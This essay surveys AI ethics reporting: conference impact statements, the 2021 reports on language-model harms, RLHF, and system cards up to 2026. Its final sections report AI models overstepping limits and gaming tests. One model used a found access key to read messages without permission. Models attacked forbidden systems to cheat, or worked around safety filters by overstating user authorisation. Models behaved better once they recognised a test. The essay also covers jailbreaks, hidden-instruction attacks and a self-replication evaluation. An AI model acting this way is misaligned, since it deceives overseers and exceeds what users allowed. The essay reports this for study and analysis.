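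In 64 of the 96 reviews, the ethics reviewer asked for additional material, such as details of an experiment's approval or a longer discussion of misuse. Reviewers asked for something to be removed in only six. They recommended identifying or discussing a problem more fully in about half of the reviews, and recommended steps to reduce it in 27%. Authors who replied to a recommendation were always willing to adopt at least part of it. One team agreed to replace a dataset of 80 million small images that its creators had withdrawn. The team said it had used the dataset because an earlier published paper had.

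Ethics reviewers were less consistent about harms that a paper shared with its whole field. One reviewer accepted that people could misuse conditional generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, but did not think this should prevent publication, because other techniques had the same problem. Another was dissatisfied when authors admitted that their approach needed a lot of data but added, in effect, that every other approach did too. This reviewer did not expect the authors to solve the problem, but wanted them to say how it affected their view of the method's value. That is a sensible compromise because authors are able to make that judgement.

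### The 2026 rules and the exemption for general methods

Several other conferences, including ones in computer vision and computational linguistics, have introduced similar rules. In 2026, ICML still required every paper to have a separate impact statement, outside the page limit. Authors could use ICML's ready-made statement word for word if the effects of their work were those "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". In that statement, authors say that their paper's goal is to advance the field and that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

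This sentence is more honest than the one NeurIPS offered in 2020, because authors who use it do not deny that their work has consequences. It is also uninformative, since it could accompany a proof about convergence or a new way to imitate voices. ICML does encourage authors to consider whether they have more to say, and reminds them that the text will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

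ICML's separate *Research Ethics* guidelines require authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application. They explicitly exempt authors from comprehensively addressing risks that "may fall outside the reasonable scope of the research", particularly those that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". The 2025 rules, ICML's *Publication Ethics*, contain the same exemption. If authors can readily foresee a harm from a general-purpose method, the exemption does not cover it.

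For 2026, NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist, which now has 16 questions. One asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" with a justification of one or two sentences, which appears with the published paper. Under the guidance, they should consider harm from technology that works as intended, from technology that gives wrong results, and from intentional or unintentional misuse. A separate code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

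The NeurIPS checklist guidance also distinguishes research with "a direct path to any negative applications" from research without one. Authors who improve the quality of generative models may reasonably point out that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. But "it is not needed to point out" that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake generators faster.

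Ho and colleagues' diffusion paper clearly calls for a warning under this guidance, and it includes one. The Transformer is harder to place because it made training faster for many purposes, as a better optimisation algorithm would, but its designers also had a definite application in translation. A direct path to a harm makes the harm easier to foresee, which is a good reason to ask the author about it, but does not make the harm larger. An algorithm that makes every image generator cheaper to train could contribute to more deepfakes than one slightly better generator, even though only the generator would require a warning under the guidance. The exemption is therefore best understood as a limit on what one author can be expected to know, not as a finding that general methods carry little risk.

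In another checklist item, NeurIPS asks what safeguards accompany the release of models or data with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models and image generators. It suggests usage rules, restrictions on access and safety filters. A paper can often skip this question if it only describes an architecture, but not easily if it releases the weights of a capable model.

In an invented example, researchers submit a theory paper proving that, under certain assumptions, a change to a standard training algorithm lets a neural network reach the same accuracy in half as many steps. On the NeurIPS checklist, they answer "N/A" to the question about effects on society and explain that the work is theoretical and carries only the general risks of advancing AI.

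Under the guidance, "N/A" here means the work has no effect on society, so their explanation contradicts their answer. "No" would be accurate, because they accept that the work could have effects but do not discuss them. The mistake is unlikely to hurt their submission, since NeurIPS does not generally treat either answer as grounds for rejection. But anyone who later counted the answers would wrongly include this paper among those whose authors saw no effects. At ICML the same authors could use the ready-made text, which fits their position.

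The authors could say something more useful in two sentences. If the result held in practice and each step cost the same as before, a training run that now costs $10 million would cost about $5 million. Developers could save the money or spend it on a larger model, and a group with only $5 million could train a model it could not afford before. The authors need not guess whether that group would make deepfakes, but they are better placed than almost anyone to say whether their assumptions are likely to hold for large networks, and the size of any effect depends on that.

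### Whether the rules are worth keeping

The main argument for the rules is that they make researchers think about harm. Some respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey agreed, and one said the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". About 16% of the respondents who had submitted papers looked for help from people other than their co-authors. Statements can also help a field develop shared expectations. They show which harms researchers commonly recognise, such as bias and loss of privacy, and therefore which they may be neglecting.

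Other respondents saw the exercise as guesswork. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. The complaint is fair from someone who proves theorems but much weaker from someone who has built an image generator. The exemption for general methods therefore addresses much of it, though authors can also use the exemption to avoid questions they could have answered.

Authors also have good reasons to write bland statements. Shevlane lists the incentive to avoid controversial topics as one of the problems with these rules. Ashurst and colleagues warn that researchers may focus on minor risks or on risks that do not threaten their employer. Of the 2020 papers, 39% had at least one author at a company. NeurIPS now tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm, but an author who writes frankly about an employer's main product also has to worry about the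 employer's reaction.

Many respondents to the survey also doubted that they were qualified to judge effects on society. The technical reviewers, whom conferences choose for their scientific knowledge, may be no better prepared. Ethics reviewers help, but at both conferences they can only comment on the papers they receive, not reject them. The organisers can reject papers in extreme cases. Rejection penalises authors, mainly by denying them the prestige of the conference, but it does not keep the research from the public, because they often post their papers online while the conference is still considering them. The GPT-3 paper had been available for months by the time NeurIPS published it.

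Timing seems to be the most serious problem. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors in 2020 had probably written their statements near the end of a project. This was partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the research was well advanced, but authors will always have a reason to put off a form that is due at submission. By then they have chosen the problem, collected the data and run the experiments. Researchers at Stanford University tried to intervene earlier, while teams could still change their plans, by making funding conditional on an ethical and social review.

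In companies, people other than the researcher make many of the decisions that determine a project's effects. Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 industry researchers and identified four influences on whether they dealt with the possible harm from their work: their relationship with product teams, a company culture that put innovation and speed first, misconceptions about what societal impact means, and a lack of support for assessing it. A conference can correct a misconception, but it does not control a company's deadlines or what a product team does with a published result. Deng and colleagues designed an assessment form for use inside companies and tried it for a week with 15 research interns, with mixed results.

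The evidence supports keeping the rules as a modest prompt, especially where ethics reviewers can ask for specific corrections. The case for treating the statements as risk assessments is much weaker, because authors seldom say how likely a harm is or who would cause it, and a conference's decision rarely depends on their answer. A statement is most likely to change something when it concerns a trained model that the developer has not yet released. The NeurIPS question about safeguards applies to this case, but the conference acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and asks authors only for a "best faith effort".

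## The 2021 reports that catalogued the harms of language models

Some researchers wrote in their impact statements that their work had only the known problems of their field, and relied on others to describe those problems. In 2021, three groups tried to describe them for large language models and disagreed about where the harm comes from.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, traced the harms of language models to how developers collect data and how readers respond to fluent text, and asked whether anyone needed such large models. Bommasani and colleagues (2021), a group of more than 100 people at Stanford University, worried that a few models were becoming the basis for many other AI systems. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*.

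### The case against ever-larger models

Bender and colleagues began with the environmental damage done before anyone uses a model. They cited an estimate that developing a Transformer, including an automated search through many possible designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what 57 average people cause in a year. Training the smaller BERT model once took only about as much energy as a flight across the United States. They were more interested in who would suffer from the damage, noting that much of the Maldives may be under water by 2100, but nobody was building large models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

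The Stanford group agreed that developers should report and reduce their emissions, but pointed out that developers can choose where to train their models. Québec gets most of its electricity from hydropower, while Estonia has relied on oil shale. A large model trained in Québec may therefore cause less pollution than a smaller one trained in Estonia.

Bender and colleagues argued that even an enormous sample of the web does not represent everybody, as developers tended to assume it would, because some people write far more of the web than others. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Software that collects pages by following links is also likely to miss small sites, such as the blogs where some older people discuss age discrimination. Filtering can then remove more. The makers of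 one large dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones, which kept out pornography but also pages from online communities run by and for gay and transgender people.

A model trained on such text learns its prejudices, as tests of GPT-3 had shown. Bender and colleagues doubted that testing could find them all, because a tester has to know beforehand which groups and insults to look for. They proposed that developers collect only as much data as they can document. GPT-3's dataset, which held 570 gigabytes of text, would probably have been much smaller under that rule.

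The paper calls language models "stochastic parrots" because, in its account, they string together words according to how those words combined in the training data, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by probability. People still read meaning into the result because they understand any text by imagining what its writer intended. Bender and colleagues gave the example of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. When a translation is fluent, readers don't see the clumsy wording that might otherwise alert them to an error.

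Bender and colleagues also doubted that making models bigger would bring the field closer to real language understanding. That doubt looks much weaker now, because larger models have since done many things that seemed to require understanding. But their argument about harm does not depend on it. The police trusted a translation they could not check, and they might have done the same with a system that understood Arabic well but occasionally made mistakes.

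The paper by Bender and colleagues has one main paragraph on deliberate misuse, which describes how extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a recruitment forum with invented members, so that a newcomer felt surrounded by like-minded people. Bender and colleagues also briefly considered dual use, noting that large language models might, for example, improve automatic captions for deaf people. They suggested marking synthetic text so that software could detect it.

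"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" urged researchers to weigh the costs of a project before starting it, when changing course is still easy, but did not propose a ban on large language models. It recommended the "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. It also rejected the excuse that a general model has too many uses to assess, arguing that although developers cannot foresee every use, they can examine the likely ones and ask who might be harmed.

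### The dispute at Google

Several of the paper's authors worked at Google, which already used BERT in its search engine. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, a magazine article that takes the authors' side, they submitted the paper to a conference in October 2020. Google fired Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after she refused to withdraw her name from the paper. The conference accepted it nine days later.

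Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave a different account. He told staff that the authors had sent the paper for internal review too late and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google had accepted her resignation. The published paper does discuss smaller models and ways to measure energy use, though the draft Google reviewed may have been different.

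The published author list includes a "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a later talk, Bender (2022) instead credited Margaret Mitchell, the other leader of Google's ethics team, and three collaborators missing from the published list. Whichever account of Gebru's departure is right, Google could decide whether its employees were allowed to put their names to a criticism of technology it was selling. The dispute gave other researchers a reason to avoid subjects that might threaten their employers.

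### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues organised their report around two ideas. The first, emergence, means that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone designing it. Programmers specified how older software performed a task, whereas a machine learning system learns the method from examples. With foundation models, even the range of tasks can be unexpected. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word, but users could teach it a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt, an ability GPT-2 had shown only traces of. GPT-3 also became much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers, an effect nobody had planned.

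The second idea, homogenization, means that developers increasingly build different products with the same methods, and eventually from the same model. An improvement to the shared model can then improve every product built on it, but defects can spread in the same way. Bender and colleagues cited research showing that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with negative sentiment. If one company adapts BERT to sort job applications and another adapts it to moderate comments, both products may treat a mention of disability as negative, even though neither company's own data contained that association.

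A hypothetical example shows why this could be worse than ordinary error. Ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the ten programs err independently, the chance that all of them reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they inherit identical mistakes from one model, all ten reject the same 10% of qualified applicants. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so an employer that tested only its own software would see no difference. Real systems would probably fall in between, because each company's adaptation of the model changes some of the errors.

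Emergence and homogenization make each other more dangerous because many developers build on the same foundation model without fully knowing what it can do or how it will fail.

Some critics objected to the name "foundation models" because they thought it implied that the models were the basis of intelligence, or at least that they were sound. One of them, the computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik, called the models castles in the air at a Stanford workshop in August 2021, saying that their language had no connection to experience of the physical world.

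Bommasani and colleagues had explained in the report that they used the word "foundation" for the models' role, because developers build other things on them, whether or not they are solid. They considered "language model" too narrow for systems that also handle images, and thought "general-purpose model" did not convey that the models were unfinished. They wrote that poorly built foundations are "a recipe for disaster" and that nobody yet knew whether these models were trustworthy. This fairly answers the charge that they had vouched for the models, but it does less to address the worry that a reassuring name would influence people who never read the explanation.

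### Misuse and AI safety in the Stanford report

The report's section on misuse covers people who do harm with abilities the model was meant to have. It predicts that foundation models will make harmful content better, cheaper and more personal. A Russian operation aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and people in Russia later paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. With a foundation model, a few editors could correct generated articles instead of paying freelancers to write them. Tailoring messages to different groups had also been expensive. In 2016, Russian operatives repackaged the same message about Syria for Black Lives Matter activists and for Texas secessionists. A model could tailor messages to many more groups, or to a single victim of harassment.

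Bommasani and colleagues expected the same models to help detect such content, despite false alarms and evasion like those seen with GPT-2. Their prediction that costs would fall was mostly right, though many influence campaigns later had more trouble finding an audience than producing text.

The section on AI safety applies the questions that Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 to language models. It focuses on the risk of global catastrophe, which it describes as more speculative than misuse but far greater in magnitude. It also notes that the models of 2021 may have been far from posing such a risk.

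A model that only predicts text has no reward to pursue, unlike the agents in the 2016 paper, but its training data includes the writing of people with goals. Being able to construct an argument helps a model predict the next sentence of a persuasive essay, so it might learn to behave as if it had aims. The report also gives the example of a robot that learns by imitating videos of people, which might try to punch its operator if the videos include boxing matches.

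Bommasani and colleagues saw two main routes to catastrophe. The first is an extreme form of homogenization, in which many critical systems depend on the same model and fail together when it encounters an unfamiliar situation. An electricity grid and its emergency backup, for example, might share a weakness that their operators did not know about. In the second, institutions use powerful models to maximise something easy to measure, such as profit or economic output, at the expense of what people want.

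### DeepMind's list of 21 risks

Weidinger and colleagues sorted risks by the kind of harm involved and the way it arises.

| Area | Risks listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | Repeating a stereotype about a religion |
| Information hazards | 3 | Revealing private data from the training text |
| Misinformation | 3 | Giving wrong medical advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Writing personalised scams |
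| Human-computer interaction | 3 | Leading users to trust a chatbot as they would a therapist |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Making jobs worse or undermining creative work |

The four malicious uses are disinformation, fraud, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and illegitimate surveillance or censorship. Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" if there was good evidence of it, or "anticipated" if researchers still needed to establish how likely it was and in what circumstances.

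Suppose a language model writes that a Tuesday election is on Wednesday. If a voter had asked for the date, this is misinformation, which the list marks as observed. If a campaigner had asked for 500 posts with the wrong date to keep opponents at home, it is disinformation, a malicious use that the list marks as anticipated. Somebody may miss the vote in either case, but only misinformation is marked as observed because in 2021 there was plenty of evidence that models made false statements and little that people were using them to deceive the public.

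Weidinger and colleagues marked all four malicious uses as anticipated. The labels describe the state of the evidence in 2021, not how serious a risk is, and they soon went out of date. The researchers suggested that scammers might let a model handle the first few messages, identify the most gullible people, and pass them to a human. The romance scam that OpenAI described in 2026 worked in much the same way.

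The list is more useful for its explanations of how each harm arises. A model can produce falsehoods, for instance, even if every sentence in its training data is true. After training on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", it may assign a high probability to "Leila owns a cat". Removing false statements from the data would therefore not solve the problem. By contrast, removing a phone number from the data can reduce the risk that a model will leak it.

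Weidinger and colleagues also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time. Suppose, hypothetically, that each model answers 1,000 questions. Users of the more accurate model come to trust it and act on every answer, including the ten wrong ones. Users of the less accurate model soon learn to check its answers, and act on only ten without checking, of which about five are wrong. The more accurate model then leads to about twice as many mistaken actions. Whether this happens in practice depends on how people behave, so testing accuracy alone cannot show which model is more hazardous.

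Weidinger and colleagues deliberately limited the scope of their list. They left out harms from training, such as poor conditions for the people who label data, and did not weigh risks against benefits. They also excluded superintelligence and other risks that depended on abilities they thought were several years away.

### How much attention misuse received

None of these works was mainly about misuse, which had dominated OpenAI's discussion of GPT-2. Their lengths and formats differ too much for an exact comparison, so only a rough count is possible. In that count, social harm covers unfair treatment of groups and effects on the economy, the environment and the distribution of power.

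| Work | Misuse | Accidents | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | One main paragraph in ten pages | Mistranslation and leaked data, about half a page | Most of the paper |
| Bommasani and colleagues | 4 of about 158 pages | 9 pages, on robustness and AI safety | 24 pages |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 4 of 21 risks | 9 risks | 8 risks |

The boundary between accidents and social harm is partly a matter of choice. A biased hiring tool could be called an accident because nobody intended the bias, but it is counted here as social harm because it disadvantages a group. The low figures for misuse are more reliable, since all three works treat misuse separately. Even social harm takes up only about 15% of the Stanford report, which is mostly about capabilities, applications and technology.

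### From 21 risks to more than 1,700

*Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) used the categories in DeepMind's list to group the concerns that language researchers raised in their ethics statements, partly because most alternatives discussed problems without offering a system for sorting them. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), researchers have also used the list to classify incidents reported in the news.

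Its largest descendant is the AI Risk Repository, a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues set out in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) to reconcile the many existing lists of risks, which sometimes used the same word for different problems. "Privacy", for instance, could refer to a model leaking its training data or a government spying on its citizens. By March 2026, the team had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

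The Repository classifies each risk by its cause and by the kind of harm. The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. The kinds of harm are divided into seven domains with 24 subdomains. In the election example, both cases occur after release. The model's mistake is an unintentional act by an AI and belongs under misinformation, while the campaigner's posts are an intentional act by a human and belong under malicious actors.

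The first six domains closely follow DeepMind's six areas. The seventh, on the safety and failures of AI systems, includes some of the dangers that Weidinger and colleagues left out. Three of the 24 subdomains cover misuse.

The two questions about cause do not always have clear answers. For 21% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded, the source document either described an interaction between a human and an AI or did not make clear which was responsible. Only 3% of the documents discussed the welfare of AI systems and 7% discussed risks from several AI systems interacting, but these figures measure how often people write about a danger, which may have little to do with how large it is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) also criticizes the Repository for not showing how to measure any of the risks it lists, though the Repository never aimed to do this.

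The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers eight topics, compared with 21 on DeepMind's list. Four of the eight fall under malicious use: criminal use of generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The other four are unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. DeepMind's list also has four misuse topics, so misuse makes up a larger share of the 2026 report. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition does not.

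### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Critics of this shift argue that speculation about catastrophe diverts limited attention, money and regulators' time from people whom AI is already harming. They add that it suits companies, because a firm that warns about a future superintelligent machine sounds responsible and may face fewer questions about its present data, working conditions or customers. The four researchers credited on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper made this case in March 2023, in reply to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They wanted regulation to focus on what companies were already doing.

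People who prioritize catastrophic risks reply that a harm can be worth preventing before anyone has observed it, especially if it could be irreversible. Fraud, for example, was labeled "anticipated" before it occurred. They also argue that concern about catastrophe need not compete with concern about immediate harms, and some evidence supports this. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout.

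That finding is about public opinion, but the critics are at least as concerned with what companies and governments do. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compared OpenAI's policy on severe harm with the Repository's 24 subdomains and found that the policy called for tests of only a small minority of the risks. This shows how narrow such a policy can be, but a policy about severe harm will naturally leave out much of the list, and OpenAI has other rules for other harms. The international report also deliberately concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems. To show that catastrophic risks had crowded out the rest, critics would need evidence that work on bias or privacy had lost staff or funding as a result.

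Some work serves both sides. Better methods for finding inherited defects could help the job applicant whom every employer rejects, and could also reveal a weakness shared by several critical systems. Other work, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, does nothing for the applicant, so a laboratory with a fixed number of evaluators has to decide how many to assign to each side.

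## The GPT-4 system card of 2023 and the reports that followed it

Around the time of the 2021 surveys, developers began training language models to avoid some of the harms the surveys described. They could then report results, such as how often a model refused dangerous requests before and after training. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described the model's risks in a separate document called a system card. By 2026 such a card could run to 200 pages, much of it about how the model behaves when no one has asked it to do harm.

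### Training models to avoid harm

GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions or an insult with more insults. In early 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. Contractors also ranked different answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers that score highly.

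The reward model learns from pairs of answers. The difference between their scores, r, becomes a prediction of which one a person would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a refusal scores 2 and instructions for stealing a car score 0, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the refusal is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. If contractors keep choosing the instructions, training adjusts the scores until the prediction fits their choices.

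Reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces harmful outputs only if the people ranking the outputs count harm as a fault. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and it reversed that order only for the final evaluation. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted for toxic text, presumably because it followed instructions better.

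Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made avoiding harm a separate goal. In late 2021 its researchers proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest and harmless". The next year they collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, paid workers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so that the model could be trained to avoid such replies. The two goals conflicted, as a model trained too much against harm gave evasive answers to harmless questions.

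### From the model card to the system card

A format for publishing such results already existed. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the model card, a page or two that a developer publishes with a trained model. It lists the model's intended uses, the uses its developer advises against, and ethical considerations. It also gives test results for separate groups, such as older women, as well as an average. One of their examples was a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. A card that short works well for a model with one function, but less well for GPT-4, which could write code, explain a joke in a picture and pass a bar exam.

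A system card describes a model and the safeguards around it. The one attached to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers usage rules, access limits and monitoring for abuse. It lists 12 risks that OpenAI explored. Disinformation, weapons and cybersecurity are mainly misuse risks. Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), biased treatment of groups, users' overreliance on the model and "risky emergent behaviors" would mostly cause accidental harm. Three other risks are structural: economic effects, a faster race between developers, and interactions with other systems. Harmful content and privacy could fall under either misuse or accident. OpenAI acknowledged that its categories overlap and did not rank them.

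### The outside experts

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing and changing it. The company recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare for red teaming, in which people try to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. The experts tested the model by hand over several rounds, starting with the areas that seemed most dangerous and returning as OpenAI added safeguards.

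OpenAI needed specialists because a layperson cannot tell whether a model's instructions for making a dangerous substance would work. It admitted that its choice of specialists had probably influenced what they found. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and a background in academia or industry, so they were likely to look for the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

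The GPT-4 system card compares two versions of the model. GPT-4-early had been trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards. GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released, had further training for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-early was better than previous models at helping to plan attacks and find sellers of illegal goods. When an expert asked about making a dangerous chemical at home, GPT-4-early supplied the steps, which OpenAI removed from the published card, and GPT-4-launch refused. OpenAI had used findings from expert testing to collect more training data on requests of this kind.

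The published examples of the early version's behaviour give some idea of what a person could get from GPT-4 if the safeguards failed. OpenAI selected them to illustrate problems, so they do not show how often either version misbehaved. The card also does not cover images or custom fine-tuning.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather resources without human help, a danger that OpenAI called speculative. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether the model, given a little money and access to cloud computing, could earn more and set up further copies.

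ARC concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet replicate autonomously. Its testers did not have the final version of the model and could not fine-tune it for the task, so the result did not show that nobody could get GPT-4 to replicate. But it was an early case of an outside group carrying out a dangerous-capability evaluation before a company released a model. Such an evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm.

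### What the safety training achieved

After ordinary RLHF, OpenAI's models still gave some advice on committing crimes and refused some innocent requests. OpenAI dealt with both problems by using GPT-4 as a grader. It received a prompt, an answer and a written rubric, and sorted the answer into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, forbidden content, or a safe answer. Training then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and penalised refusals of harmless ones. An early version of GPT-4 had refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later version discouraged smoking but suggested some shops.

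| Measure | Change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Answering requests for forbidden content | 82% less often |
| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive subjects, such as self-harm | 29% more often |
| Toxic text on a standard set of prompts | From 6.48% to 0.73% of outputs |

The first figure means that for every 100 forbidden requests that GPT-3.5 answered, GPT-4 would answer about 18. These are large improvements, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its safety training. Comparing the early and launched versions of GPT-4 would better isolate the effect of that training, but OpenAI illustrated that comparison mostly with selected examples.

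The figures are also averages over fixed prompts, whereas an attacker can keep rewording a request. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's training, still worked on GPT-4, and that the company therefore also needed to monitor users.

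Before the further training, GPT-4 was well calibrated, which means that when it gave answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them were right. Afterwards its confidence was a much poorer guide to its accuracy, though its average score on exam questions stayed the same. Poorer calibration matters for overreliance because people who use a model for advice need some sign of when to doubt it.

### What OpenAI left out

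The Transformer paper described its network in detail without discussing harm, whereas OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's potential harms and almost nothing about its network. The technical report gives no details of the model's size, hardware, computing, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how much to disclose.

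Critics objected that this secrecy made the risk section harder to check. Ben Schmidt, of the AI company Nomic, argued that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where not to use it. Bender and colleagues had made a similar case for documenting training data. An example in the technical report supports the critics. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test questions, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it dropped the BIG-bench results. Outsiders could not have checked this without the data.

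Safety is a stronger reason for withholding some details than others. A full description of the design and training could have helped competitors build an equally capable model sooner, as Leahy thought the GPT-3 paper had done. A summary of the training text's sources would have helped competitors less, and users could have learned more from it about likely biases. OpenAI gave its commercial and safety reasons together, so outsiders cannot tell which one led it to omit that summary.

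### Two system cards from September 2026

Developers now publish system cards for most major releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company offers in two forms. Fable is for the public and blocks many requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser restrictions.

| Subject | Approximate pages |
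|---|---|
| The model's own conduct | 49 |
| Misuse, including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful requests | 39 |
| Model welfare | 27 |
| Abilities in general | 40 |

Conduct here means what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, such as getting around a restriction or misreporting its work. Only one of the 12 items on the GPT-4 list was mainly about conduct. The chapter on conduct also has a few pages on whether the model cooperates with misuse, so the difference in length between the two subjects is smaller than it appears in the table. Model welfare concerns the interests a model might have.

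Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A version without safeguards scored high on running an influence campaign, but the people it influenced were simulated, and Anthropic reported this worrying result as inconclusive. Anthropic also reported that the model answered single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors.

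Anthropic found that the model worked around a safety filter or a faulty permission check in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It described these cases as attempts to finish the user's task, with no sign of a separate goal. It still raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

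OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the safety of the release. Three are mainly about the model's behavior and how well people can monitor it, two are about harmful requests, and two cover both. OpenAI wrote the card after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a cybersecurity evaluation that July.

To estimate how Astra would behave at work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to other models. Astra received the original conversation up to a certain point and produced the next turn, while another model simulated the computer's responses. A monitoring program graded Astra's conduct from 0 to 4, where 3 or higher meant that a reasonable user would strongly object. Astra received 34 such grades, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34 cases, a user asked Astra to find out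 why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret access key in a running service and used it to read messages without asking for permission.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would cheat. It gave them very hard hacking problems and planted the answer in a nearby system that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra's restraint evidently did not carry over to a similar situation. The UK AI Security Institute put it in a different simulation, where earlier attempts at a problem had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on, and it attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. Explicitly forbidding internet access reduced this to 2 of 500. OpenAI later added a warning to the card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable.

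The card gives results for attacks by outsiders over repeated attempts as well as single ones. One test used instructions hidden in files or web pages to try to turn the model against its user. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. This figure is more useful than a single average for judging what a persistent attacker could do.

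Companies use their cards to support decisions about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. More testing has not made these decisions transparent. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's next model, the blogger thezvi mostly agreed with the company's conclusions on biology but wanted to know what test result would have changed them.

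### When models recognise tests

A behavioural test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. By 2025, models often wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy*, a newsletter article, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would "generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. Anthropic added that earlier models might have recognised the tests too and played along.

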